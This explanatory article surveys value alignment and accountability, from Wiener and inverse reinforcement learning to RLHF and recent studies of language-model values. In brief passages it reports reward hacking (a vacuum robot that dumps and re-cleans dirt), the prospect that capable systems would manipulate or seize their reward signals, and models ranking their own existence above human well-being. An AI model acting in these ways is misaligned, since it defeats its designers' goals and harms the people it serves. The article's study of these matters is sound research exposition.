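# Value alignment, value misalignment and the accountability of autonomous systems

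## Where the question comes from

Value alignment is the fit between what an AI system pursues or does and the human values it should serve, such as honesty, health or the safety of people nearby. Researchers call a failure of that fit value misalignment. A delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian to arrive on time is misaligned because it is pursuing the wrong thing, whereas one that drops a parcel because its gripper is weak only lacks skill. The difference matters most for autonomous systems, machines that choose their own actions towards a goal without a person approving each one.

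An actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to others who can question and judge it. People expect this of doctors, officials and drivers. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) asked whether a machine that had learned to behave as people wish would also be accountable, and answered that it would not. Their question grew out of a worry that was then almost sixty years old.

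### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he rejected the assumption, common at the time, that machines stay under people's control because nothing can come out of them except what people have put in. He cited checkers programs that adjusted their own strategy using a record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, these programs could beat the people who had programmed them, with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

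Most of Wiener's examples of danger involve machines that obey literally rather than rebel. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output may go bankrupt making unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns warfare from war games may win on points but lose the country if the rules of the game do not match what the country wants. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interfere with had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

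Later authors often quote this sentence without its middle, which explains that people cannot interfere because the machine acts too fast for them to get the information they need before it has finished. Wiener spent much of the article on this problem. He thought that learning techniques deprive designers and operators of an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions, and that human criticism may arrive long after it could have helped. This worry is closer to accountability. His worry about the machine's purposes became the value alignment problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites him as one of the problem's earliest exponents, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) traces it from him to the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

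### Machine ethics

One response was to give machines a morality. Researchers who tried this called their field machine ethics and began holding their own meetings in the mid-2000s. Arnold and colleagues describe it as adding some form of ethics to a system's decision procedures. Some researchers wrote duties in deontic logic, a formal language for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Others built programs that reason by analogy from earlier cases, or neural networks with parts that represent motives. All of them had to choose which ethics to add, since a utilitarian robot, which weighs outcomes, will sometimes act differently from one that follows duties.

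The philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit from explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent is a machine that its designers built to avoid bad outcomes, for instance by including a fail-safe. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to work out what to do.

Writing the considerations down proved to be the hard part. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) considered expressing an entire body of law as a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. They wrote that even a literal rendition was far beyond anyone's ability and would work badly, because legislators rely on people who already share certain background values to interpret the law flexibly. A machine may lack those values. Hand-written rules were also losing their appeal as machine learning advanced. According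 to Arnold and colleagues, many researchers stopped trying to build ethics into the whole system and instead tried to constrain it from outside, so that it could not escape and do damage.

### Rewards, policies and a cup of coffee

Russell and his co-authors propose an alternative that requires some terms to explain. A household robot that brings an elderly man his coffee in bed will serve as an example.

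Engineers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a model of choice in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. The model has states (where the robot stands, whether it holds a full cup), actions (walk fast, walk slowly, wait) and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Suppose the robot can walk to the bedroom fast, which takes one unit of time and causes a spill one time in ten, or slowly, which takes three units and never causes a spill. The robot's earlier actions do not affect these odds unless the designer includes them in the state.

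A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step. Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, a blog post for lay readers, writes it as R(s, a, s′), because the number depends on the state before the action, the action itself and the state after it. Let the designer set +10 for a delivered cup, −1 for each unit of time and −20 for a spill, which ends the attempt. A policy is a rule that says what the robot does in each state, for example "with a full cup, walk slowly". The best policy is the one with the highest expected total:

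- walking fast: −1 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 20) = 6
- walking slowly: −3 + 10 = 7

The robot should walk slowly. If the designer had put the spill at −5, the fast walk would have scored higher, 7.5 to 7. The numbers determine the robot's pace without an explicit rule, so a designer who misjudges one of them may get different behaviour. In longer tasks, engineers usually make later rewards count for less by maximising the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

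In reinforcement learning the robot does not know the odds in advance. It acts, receives rewards and punishments, and shifts its policy towards whatever brought the higher total. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off more or less at random, then learns through many rounds of trial and error to heat the room when it is cold. Gabriel and Ghazavi explain that many such learners also have a model that predicts how the environment will respond and a value function that estimates the long-run worth of each state. "Value" is a technical term here and has no moral meaning. A full cup at the bedroom door has a high value because a reward is close.

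### Inferring the reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the designer must write the reward function, and it is easy to write a bad one. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from the standard AI textbook, which Russell co-wrote. A robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, forever. The designer should have rewarded a clean floor instead. Russell and colleagues also expect that very capable systems would try to manipulate their reward signals or take direct control of them.

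Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the problem. It takes behaviour as input and outputs a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell presented three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. In the coffee example, suppose the man carries his own cup while the robot records him. He faces the same odds as the robot did, and he walks slowly. If the robot already has the other numbers, it can calculate that a spill reduces his reward by at least 10, since with any smaller reduction the fast walk would have been the better choice, but it cannot tell whether the reduction is 10, 20 or 200. Ng and Russell found that, in general, a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, and they had to add heuristics to choose among them.

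Kasenberg gives two reasons for the robot to use a reward function instead of copying the man. The robot will never see a demonstration for every situation, and it may be unable to make the same movements as the demonstrator because its body is different, with wheels instead of legs, for example.

Russell explained the idea to a general audience in an interview, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), and he too used coffee as an example. A domestic robot sees a person get out of bed, grind up some brown things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then look happy. From this it should learn that coffee is part of what people value in the morning. Books, films and the web would supply far more evidence, including who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why. Russell acknowledged that there might be "bits and pieces left in the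 corners", values that the machine does not understand or that people dispute. He hoped that a machine that got the basics right could be shown to be fairly harmless.

The proposal was modest in print. Russell, Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote their article as a catalogue of research topics, and an earlier draft was the basis for an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Most of the article covers labour markets, law, software verification and computer security. IRL appears in a single sentence, as something that "may offer a viable approach" to systems that acquire values as they run, and the next sentence mentions other approaches.

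Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues soon fixed an obvious fault in the simple version, which was that a robot that adopted the man's reward function would want coffee for itself. In their formulation, the robot's one fixed objective is to maximise the man's reward, but it starts out uncertain what that reward is. They model this as a cooperative game in which the man and the robot receive the same payoff, which gives him a reason to teach the robot what he wants and gives the robot a reason to learn it.

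### How language models get their behaviour

The work described so far concerned robots and programs that learn from rewards, but most people now use language models, whose behaviour comes from several stages of training. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next fragment of text in a vast collection, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert shows one that, given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, supplies George W. Bush and then continues with calendar trivia and other scraps of web text. Developers next fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly,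 with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. The reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Newer training methods add rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics.

Written principles can replace part of the annotators' work. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a model trained with Constitutional AI criticises and revises its own outputs against a set of principles, and the criticisms serve as the training signal, so its final behaviour depends on how good the principles are. Anthropic began training its Claude models with this technique in 2023 and now gives its written constitution a larger role in training. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the current version, published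 in January 2026, to produce synthetic training data and rank responses.

The older vocabulary still applies loosely. The language model is the policy, a whole answer is usually one action, and the reward is a number assigned to that answer. Reward modeling resembles inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because both estimate a reward from evidence of what people prefer, but annotators state their preferences when asked, while IRL infers them from behavior. The written principles resemble earlier work in machine ethics, although developers use them mainly for training.

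### The 2017 paper and its thesis

Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz wrote their paper before any of these language models existed, and presented it at a workshop on AI, ethics and society held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. All three worked in the computer science department at Tufts University, where Scheutz was Kasenberg's adviser. Much of their argument draws on research into how people and robots interact, where someone is usually standing next to the machine and may well ask it a question.

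They were responding to the suggestion that IRL could bring about value alignment. They interpreted it more strongly than Russell and his co-authors had stated it, as a proposal to train systems in ethical conduct by observation, with only minor gaps remaining. They credited the approach with directing attention to what a system does, which avoids long disputes about whether machines are conscious or count as persons. They also agreed that nobody could write all of morality into a machine by hand. Their case rests on conceptual argument and a few toy problems, such as a simulated shop in which an agent learns to steal. They did not test it on people.

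They argue that a system that has only learned to reproduce the behaviour people want cannot account for its actions, that is, it cannot give its intentions, its reasons, the norms that applied or the alternatives it passed over. They conclude that designers should combine learning with norms (shared expectations about what one must, may or must not do) that the system represents explicitly and uses in its decisions, so that people can inspect and correct them.

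The paper's main subject is the question in its subtitle, "What Will Keep Systems Accountable?", rather than the contrast between alignment and misalignment in its title. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the phrase "value alignment" is used because a system's behaviour should agree with human values, but the values need not be represented inside it in a form that people can inspect and change. This is why they found alignment insufficient. Suppose a robot that usually brings a man his coffee leaves it in the kitchen one morning. It may have been right to do so, because he has a blood test at ten and went without coffee on earlier test days. His daughter asks the robot why there is no coffee. If it has only a reward function estimated from several hundred mornings, it can give her only numbers. If the robot was mistaken and the test was last week, she will find no rule about blood tests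 to correct.

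## What it means for an AI system to hold human values

People who say that a machine has human values may mean that its behaviour fits what people value. They may instead mean that it represents a value internally, as a rule or a learned signal, and uses it to decide what to do. Or they may mean that it cares, as a person may be upset about having told a lie. A system can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others.

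*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) mentions a machine that is honest only as often as the average person. Suppose a clinic's telephone assistant learned its job from recordings of receptionists, who told callers the truth about waiting times nine times out of ten. The assistant now does the same. Its behaviour matches what receptionists do, but not what callers want from a clinic, and probably not what the receptionists themselves think is right.

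The assistant might represent honesty and still mislead one caller in ten. It could contain a signal that reliably distinguishes true answers from false ones and influences its choice, but too weakly to prevail every time. A simpler assistant that could only read out the length of the queue would always give true answers without representing honesty. A receptionist who has misled a caller may feel bad about it and ring back, but a record of nine true answers in ten does not show whether she, or the assistant, cares about the truth.

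Arnold and colleagues use "alignment" to mean only behaviour that fits human values, and they want systems to represent those values as well. They do not require a system to care, because they see no need to treat feelings and pain as conditions of ethical competence. They add that praise and blame give a system information about what it should do, even if it feels nothing. It seems reasonable to require no more than this for accountability. A caller who was told "twenty minutes" and waited two hours wants to know why it happened and whether it will happen again, and could not learn either from the system's remorse.

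### Six things to align with

A claim that an AI system's behaviour is aligned is incomplete until someone specifies what the behaviour should align with. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have if rational and well informed, their interests, and values. By values he means what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

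The six often agree, and it takes a slightly contrived case to make them all differ. An elderly man has palpitations and blames coffee. He tells his household robot to get rid of all the coffee in the house, where his wife keeps her own tin. Every night at ten he gets up and makes himself a cup anyway. His new tablets are causing the palpitations, and the robot could tell him so. If he knew this, he would want his evening coffee back, although it ruins his sleep.

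| Target | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Throws out all the coffee, including his wife's tin |
| Expressed intentions | Stops making him coffee and leaves the tin alone |
| Revealed preferences | Has a cup ready for him at ten |
| Informed preferences | Arranges a review of his tablets and goes on making evening coffee |
| Interests | Arranges the review and quietly serves him decaffeinated coffee |
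| Values | Tells him about the tablets and his sleep, and lets him decide |

Gabriel finds a problem with each of the first five. Following instructions literally can produce results that the person did not want, as it did for King Midas. Intentions can be misinformed or malicious. People's choices often harm them, and many people also have preferences about how others should live. People who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little. Better information and clearer reasoning do not remove these problems, since a well-informed person can still want to be cruel. Interests come closer, but they do not settle conflicts between people, and theft is often in the thief's interest but still wrong.

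Gabriel prefers values partly because they can combine the other targets. For example, a principle might tell a robot to follow a person's directions unless doing so would harm someone else. But a machine can only align with people's beliefs about value, and these differ. Gabriel therefore thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. He considers it unlikely that anyone will identify the one true morality, and unnecessary. Such agreement is easiest to imagine on broad matters such as human rights, and it is harder to see how it would settle whether a robot may serve a man decaffeinated coffee without telling him.

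### Copying people or starting from principles

After choosing a target, a designer still has to build it into the machine. Kim and colleagues divide the methods for doing this into two kinds. Mimetic alignment imitates what people do, choose or say, using sources such as surveys and large collections of behavioural data. The clinic's assistant is an example. Anchored alignment ties the machine's behaviour to intrinsic values, such as honesty, fairness and health, which are worth having for their own sake. Money is not an intrinsic value, because it is worth having only for what it buys. A language model that learned from both annotators' choices and a written constitution would be a hybrid of the two methods.

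Kim and colleagues favour anchoring, and their main argument is an old one in moral philosophy, that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". "Many people find deception unethical" is a descriptive statement, which a survey could confirm. "Lying is unethical" is normative, meaning that it guides action. Applied to a machine that learns from people, the argument runs as follows:

1. What the machine learns by watching, polling or reading people is descriptive. It concerns what they do, choose or say.
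2. "The machine ought to do X" is normative.
3. If a set of premises fully grounds a normative conclusion, at least one of those premises is normative.
4. Therefore nothing that the machine learns in this way can establish, by itself, what it ought to do.

Kim and colleagues put the third step in symbols. For any argument, let Np mean that some premise is normative, Nc that the conclusion is normative, and Gc that the premises alone ground the conclusion. Then (Nc ∧ Gc) → Np, so if no premise is normative, either the conclusion is not normative or the premises do not ground it. The grounding condition is needed because a conclusion that contains a normative claim can follow validly from a purely factual premise. For example, "few people tell the truth" validly implies that either not everyone is truthful or deception is ethical, but it supports only the first half of that conclusion.

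Kim and colleagues accept that facts about what people value would yield conclusions about what a machine should do if we added the missing premise that machines ought to have our values. But they argue against that premise. Research on dishonesty shows that most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would cause harm. They also argue that the premise defeats itself, because people do not want to have all the values they observe in one another, knowing that they will see bad conduct as well as good.

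This reply works if "our values" means whatever values people's conduct displays. It is weaker if the phrase means what people would endorse on reflection, since few people would endorse petty cheating, and a system could learn a good deal about what they endorse from what they say. But the claim that machines ought to do what people endorse on reflection is also a normative premise, which somebody has to choose and defend. Inverse reinforcement learning depends on a normative premise too. In the cooperative version, the designers stipulated that the robot should maximise the man's reward, a premise they could not have derived by watching him. On this argument, systems can still learn a lot from observation, but designers cannot avoid a moral decision by collecting more data.

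Sometimes the added premise is easy to spot. The Moral Machine, a website of the MIT Media Lab, asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and collected over 30 million responses. One group of researchers used these responses to choose whichever option scored highest under a voting rule. Their method depends on the premise that the highest-scoring option is the right one. As a counterexample, Kim and colleagues cite a vote from the 1830s, in which delegates to Pennsylvania's constitutional convention decided by 77 to 45 to deny black men the right to vote.

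### Tay and the wheelchair

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter. Many of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, its replies came to resemble theirs, and Microsoft ended the experiment. A robot wheelchair built by Johnson and Kuipers also learned by observing people, but it behaved well, keeping to the right as the pedestrians around it did. Kim and colleagues remark that on a crowded New York street the same method would have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostled its way along.

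They classify the wheelchair as a hybrid because its builders had picked a setting in which people behaved properly. This makes the boundary hard to draw, since Microsoft also picked the setting in which Tay learned, and one could say that Tay had an anchor too, only a poor one. The comparison does support the conclusion of the is-ought argument. Both machines imitated the people around them, and the results differed because of whom they imitated, but the designers could not learn from the data whom to choose.

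Imitation is also a problem for a machine that must account for its acts, because a faithful imitator of people would learn to justify those acts falsely. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people who have done something questionable tend to justify it afterwards with false descriptions of what they did.

### A test for stealing a watch

Kim and colleagues illustrate a possible anchor with a Kantian principle. If I think certain reasons justify an action, then to be consistent I must think they justify the same action for everyone they apply to. I must therefore be able to rationally believe that my reasons would still hold if all those people acted on them.

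Suppose that someone sees watches on open display in a shop and plans to steal one. The plan has three parts:

- C₁: the agent would like to have an item on display in a shop.
- C₂: the agent can get away with stealing it.
- A: the agent will steal it.

The agent takes C₁ and C₂ as justifying A. The plan passes the test only if the agent can rationally believe that C₁, C₂ and A could all be true while everyone else for whom C₁ and C₂ hold also steals. But if all of them stole, the shop would install security measures and the agent could no longer get away with it, so C₂ would be false. The plan fails because it depends on other people not following it. The test does not depend on the size of the punishment, whereas the simulated shopper Arnold and colleagues describe learns to steal whenever the expected penalty is low enough.

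The effect of universal imitation depends on how the agent states its reasons. A thief might claim to be acting on a reason so specific that nobody else will ever share it, and then universal imitation would change nothing. Kim and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the agent to state the most general conditions that it takes as justifying the act. The plan therefore mentions "an item" rather than "a watch", because the thief would take anything desirable that was easy to steal.

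Applying the test also requires facts, which imitation and polling can help provide. In some places, drivers push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap because other drivers expect it and make room. Whether a self-driving car may do the same depends partly on whether local drivers find it acceptable, which the car's designers can learn from observation. Popular opinion is then one of the facts used in the test, but it doesn't settle the moral question.

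The harder requirement for a machine's designer is to provide a plan that someone can examine. Kim and colleagues suggest treating a machine's instructions as conditional plans, in which some conditions may be the outputs of neural networks. This suits a system with explicit instructions. But a language model's answer does not come with a list of the reasons that produced it, so someone would have to discover those reasons before applying the test.

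### What researchers have meant by "values"

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined whether the technical literature has settled on one of these meanings. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four much-cited papers on training models with human feedback. They ranked these by citations, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two annotators read each paper and answered a list of questions about it, such as whether it defined values and whether it treated them as fixed.

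Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% did not name the group of people whose values were supposed to count. Only 9% based values on principles. Agreement between the annotators varied widely from question to question. The last column below gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

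| Finding | Share of papers | Annotators agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Lets preferences stand for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Names no group whose values count | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Does not define values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Describes values without social context | 66% | 53% | 0.24 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

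Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the figures they list for their 15 questions average about 70%. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all papers fall into one category, so low values are less of a concern for the findings in the upper rows. They are still a concern for the last two, on which the annotators agreed about half the time. The sampling probably makes 82% too high for alignment research as a whole, because papers that cite work on learning from human feedback are likely to be about preferences. It is less likely to explain why few papers name a group, because a paper about preferences could easily have specified whose they were.

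McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues found a similar looseness in their literature review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026). They analysed 172 computer science papers from a bibliographic database and read 85 of them closely. The papers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. McKinlay and colleagues propose that values are the most general and abstract of the three, goals are what someone pursues in a particular situation because of those values, and preferences are priorities among the available options. The clinic's receptionists may value honesty and kindness, have the goal of keeping callers calm, and so prefer a vague answer to an alarming one. It would be hard to infer those values from a record of the preference alone.

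The same review describes how values shift over periods from seconds to centuries. A care robot that leaves a patient's room and meets a nurse in the corridor may immediately need to act on different values. A social media user who wanted entertainment last year may now want to protect their mental health, and a recommender system aligned with the old priority becomes misaligned even though the system has not changed. People once thought a duel was the proper response to an insult, and although they still understand honour, they now act on it differently. McKinlay and colleagues conclude that alignment is a continuing process that involves regularly checking what people want and keeping systems easy to replace. They do not say how often to check, and frequent questions about a person's values would be tiring and intrusive. Their search ended in November 2023, so it missed most of the work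 on language models.

### Whether language models have values of their own

Some researchers have turned the question round and asked whether language models acquire stable values in training, whoever's values these may be. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that they do. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They then assigned each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², choosing the numbers that best predicted the answers according to the formula

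P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. A good fit indicates that the choices behave as though they came from a single, slightly noisy ranking. The fit improved with the size of the model. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the rankings were alarming, including cases in which a model placed its own existence above human well-being.

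Smart and colleagues question whether this coherence is surprising, given that developers train models with methods based on rational choice theory. Their point is about where the coherence comes from, but coherent preferences would matter for safety whatever their origin.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers further evidence for stable values. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey. They placed models and people on the ten dimensions of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which include power, tradition and self-direction. The models formed a tight cluster outside the range of the human groups, and most were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other. Individual answers were much less steady. When the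 researchers asked two models five times to pick an emoji for a tweet, more than half of the tweets got inconsistent answers. Choosing an emoji is a poor measure of values, but the contrast illustrates how an average over 150,000 queries can be stable while single answers vary.

Other studies have found that the answers depend on how researchers ask. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises work in which models' stated values differed from their choices. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares responses of different lengths and reports that models' values are inconsistent across uses.

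In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the claim of coherence more severely. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They took outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used and built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between every version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a model is coherent, the share of comparisons a version wins should never fall as the version improves. On average, this held in only 59.5% of cases, although the same models ranked the versions correctly about 97% of the time when they compared them directly with each other.

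Letting a model reason before answering helped more than making it larger. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 25.3% to 58.2% with reasoning, while the full-sized model without reasoning reached 41.3%. Coherence was lowest on religion and personal freedom, where people also disagree.

A model can fail the test despite a clear overall trend, which most models showed, because losing a single extra comparison out of 20 is enough to break the order. A model also passes if its share of wins never changes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its results were notably flat, so it may have passed some ladders by not responding to the improvements.

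*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' preferences change with the task. Five models chose between outcomes when asked directly and while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two tasks. The trade-offs changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would exchange one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one task as in another.

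These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. Models reliably rank saving a life above receiving money, and money above debt, but the exchange rate between money and lives depends on the task. Some sensitivity to context is desirable, as the care robot in the corridor illustrates, but one result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is harder to defend. When the task was a school essay, the model ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none when given only the bare question. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences had shifted or whether it was writing what the user seemed to want. In either case, a developer who had asked only the bare question would not have predicted the rankings in the essay.

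## Why values cannot simply be read off behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats behaviour as evidence of what people want, but this evidence is incomplete. People often behave badly, very different values can produce the same behaviour, and some of what people care about most shows only in things they never do. Researchers in reward learning have known this for years, and their main reply is that a machine should also let people teach and correct it.

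### Learning from a shoplifter

Arnold and colleagues illustrate the problem of bad examples with a simulation called ShopWorld. An agent stands in a shop with 50 dollars. A trinket on the shelf costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent, which can pick it up, put it down, buy it or leave. Each step in the shop costs 0.1. An agent that walks out with the trinket without paying has stolen it, and with probability p the shop catches it and imposes a penalty of 100. Ignoring the small cost of time, the options are worth:

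- leaving with nothing: 0
- buying: 60 − 30 = 30
- stealing: 60 − 100p

Stealing beats buying whenever p is below 0.3. If the shop catches one thief in ten, stealing is worth 50, and a reinforcement learner will settle on it. These rules let a thief keep the trinket's value even when caught. If a caught thief had to return the trinket, stealing would be worth 60 − 160p and the threshold would fall to about 0.19. If the trinket cost more than the agent's 50 dollars, the agent could only steal or go without, and under the original rules stealing would be the better choice whenever p was below 0.6.

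An IRL system that watches agents that shoplift will learn to shoplift too. Arnold and colleagues concede that any method of learning morality by observation has this problem. They object to IRL in particular because its opacity makes the fault hard to correct by other means, such as talking to the system.

Watching honest people, as a defender of IRL might suggest, helps only when dishonest people would act differently. Suppose a shopper pays for the trinket although the shop catches only one thief in ten. A system that knows the other numbers can work out that she values not stealing at 20 or more, apart from the risk of punishment, since otherwise she would have stolen. But in a shop that catches half of all thieves, stealing is worth 10 and buying 30, so a customer with no objection to stealing would also pay, and the system could not tell her from an honest one using recordings from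 that shop.

### One policy, many explanations

Recordings from several shops with different levels of security would help here. If people always chose the best available action, a machine that could watch them in every possible environment could work out their values, apart from harmless ambiguities such as the scale of reward. But people make mistakes, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a machine that doesn't know what kind of mistakes they make cannot work out their values from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

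A person can be modelled as a reward function R and a planner f, which covers everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and errors. The person's policy is then π = f(R). Even if a machine had π in full and could predict what the person would do in every situation, it could not recover R from π alone, because for any reward function there is some planner that produces π from it. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

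Some of these explanations are the reverse of others. Let −f be the planner that treats every reward function as f would treat its negative, so that (−f)(R) = f(−R). Then (−f)(−R) = f(R) = π. A shopper who steals the trinket therefore fits all the following descriptions.

| Planner | Reward function | The shopper on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | R | Wants the trinket and gets it in the cheapest way |
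| Anti-rational | −R | Hates having the trinket and always does what she likes least |
| Indifferent | 0 | Wants nothing and takes the trinket anyway |

All three readings predict the same actions in every shop, so more recordings cannot rule any of them out. But a robot designed to help her would bring her trinkets on the first reading and keep them away from her on the second. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the robot does, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

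### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. It seems natural to dismiss the shopper who hates everything she takes on the same grounds. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea with a standard measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Their argument runs as follows:

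1. A program for any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour becomes a program for π with one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". So no such pair can be much simpler than π.
2. A program for π becomes a program for an absurd pair with a few more instructions, for example "do π whatever the reward" together with a reward of zero. So the absurd pair is hardly more complex than π.
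3. Therefore the absurd pair is about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so the true account of a person and its exact opposite are also about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true account is much more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify where a person departs from rationality and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Someone must also decide which departures count as mistakes, and people disagree about that across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could express the true account in a single character. But even if the true account were no more complex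 than its opposite, simplicity would give no reason to choose it.

People nevertheless guess each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not get from observing behaviour. Examples might be "people usually avoid pain" and "a drunk man is a poor judge of his own interests". With a few of these assumptions, a machine could rule out the explanation that the shopper hates trinkets. But designers have to supply them, as one would expect if no "ought" follows from an "is".

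Evidence of how an agent reached a decision can also help identify its values. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The call fits both of these opposite motives, but a record of how she decided would show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. Reading such a record requires knowing what its parts stand for, which is hard with a human brain but should be easier with a machine whose designers gave it explicit reasons, as Arnold and colleagues want.

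The normative assumptions also have to be accurate. IRL systems commonly assume that people choose optimally, or that they choose with some random noise but are more likely to take better actions. When certain noisy models are exactly right, the learned reward function ranks policies in the same order as the true one. However, Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model of how people choose can lead to very large errors in the learned reward.

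A robot can misjudge the values of the man with the coffee if he is wrong about his odds of a spill. A spill is worth −20 to him and happens on one fast walk in ten, so he should walk slowly. But if he believes he spills only one time in twenty, he will value the fast walk at −1 + (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 20) = 7.5, against 7 for the slow walk, and he will hurry. A robot that assumes he knows the real odds will value the fast walk at −1 + (0.9 × 10) − 0.1c, where −c is the value of a spill to him. This is at least 7 only if c is 10 or less, so the robot will conclude that c is at most 10, when it is really 20.

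### What nobody does

A reinforcement learner learns by trial and error, which is unacceptable for acts such as stabbing someone. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids the need to try such acts, but the system sees only the situations that other people happen to enter. Arnold and colleagues point out that this is a reason for having norms, which allow people to avoid certain acts without anyone having to experience the results.

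Suppose a household robot has recordings of several hundred mornings in a man's home, and nobody in them gives his heart tablets to his visiting grandson. The recordings would look the same whether everyone regarded this as unthinkable or the subject had never come up. A reward function fitted to them will still give the act a score, extrapolated from whatever features the designers chose to include.

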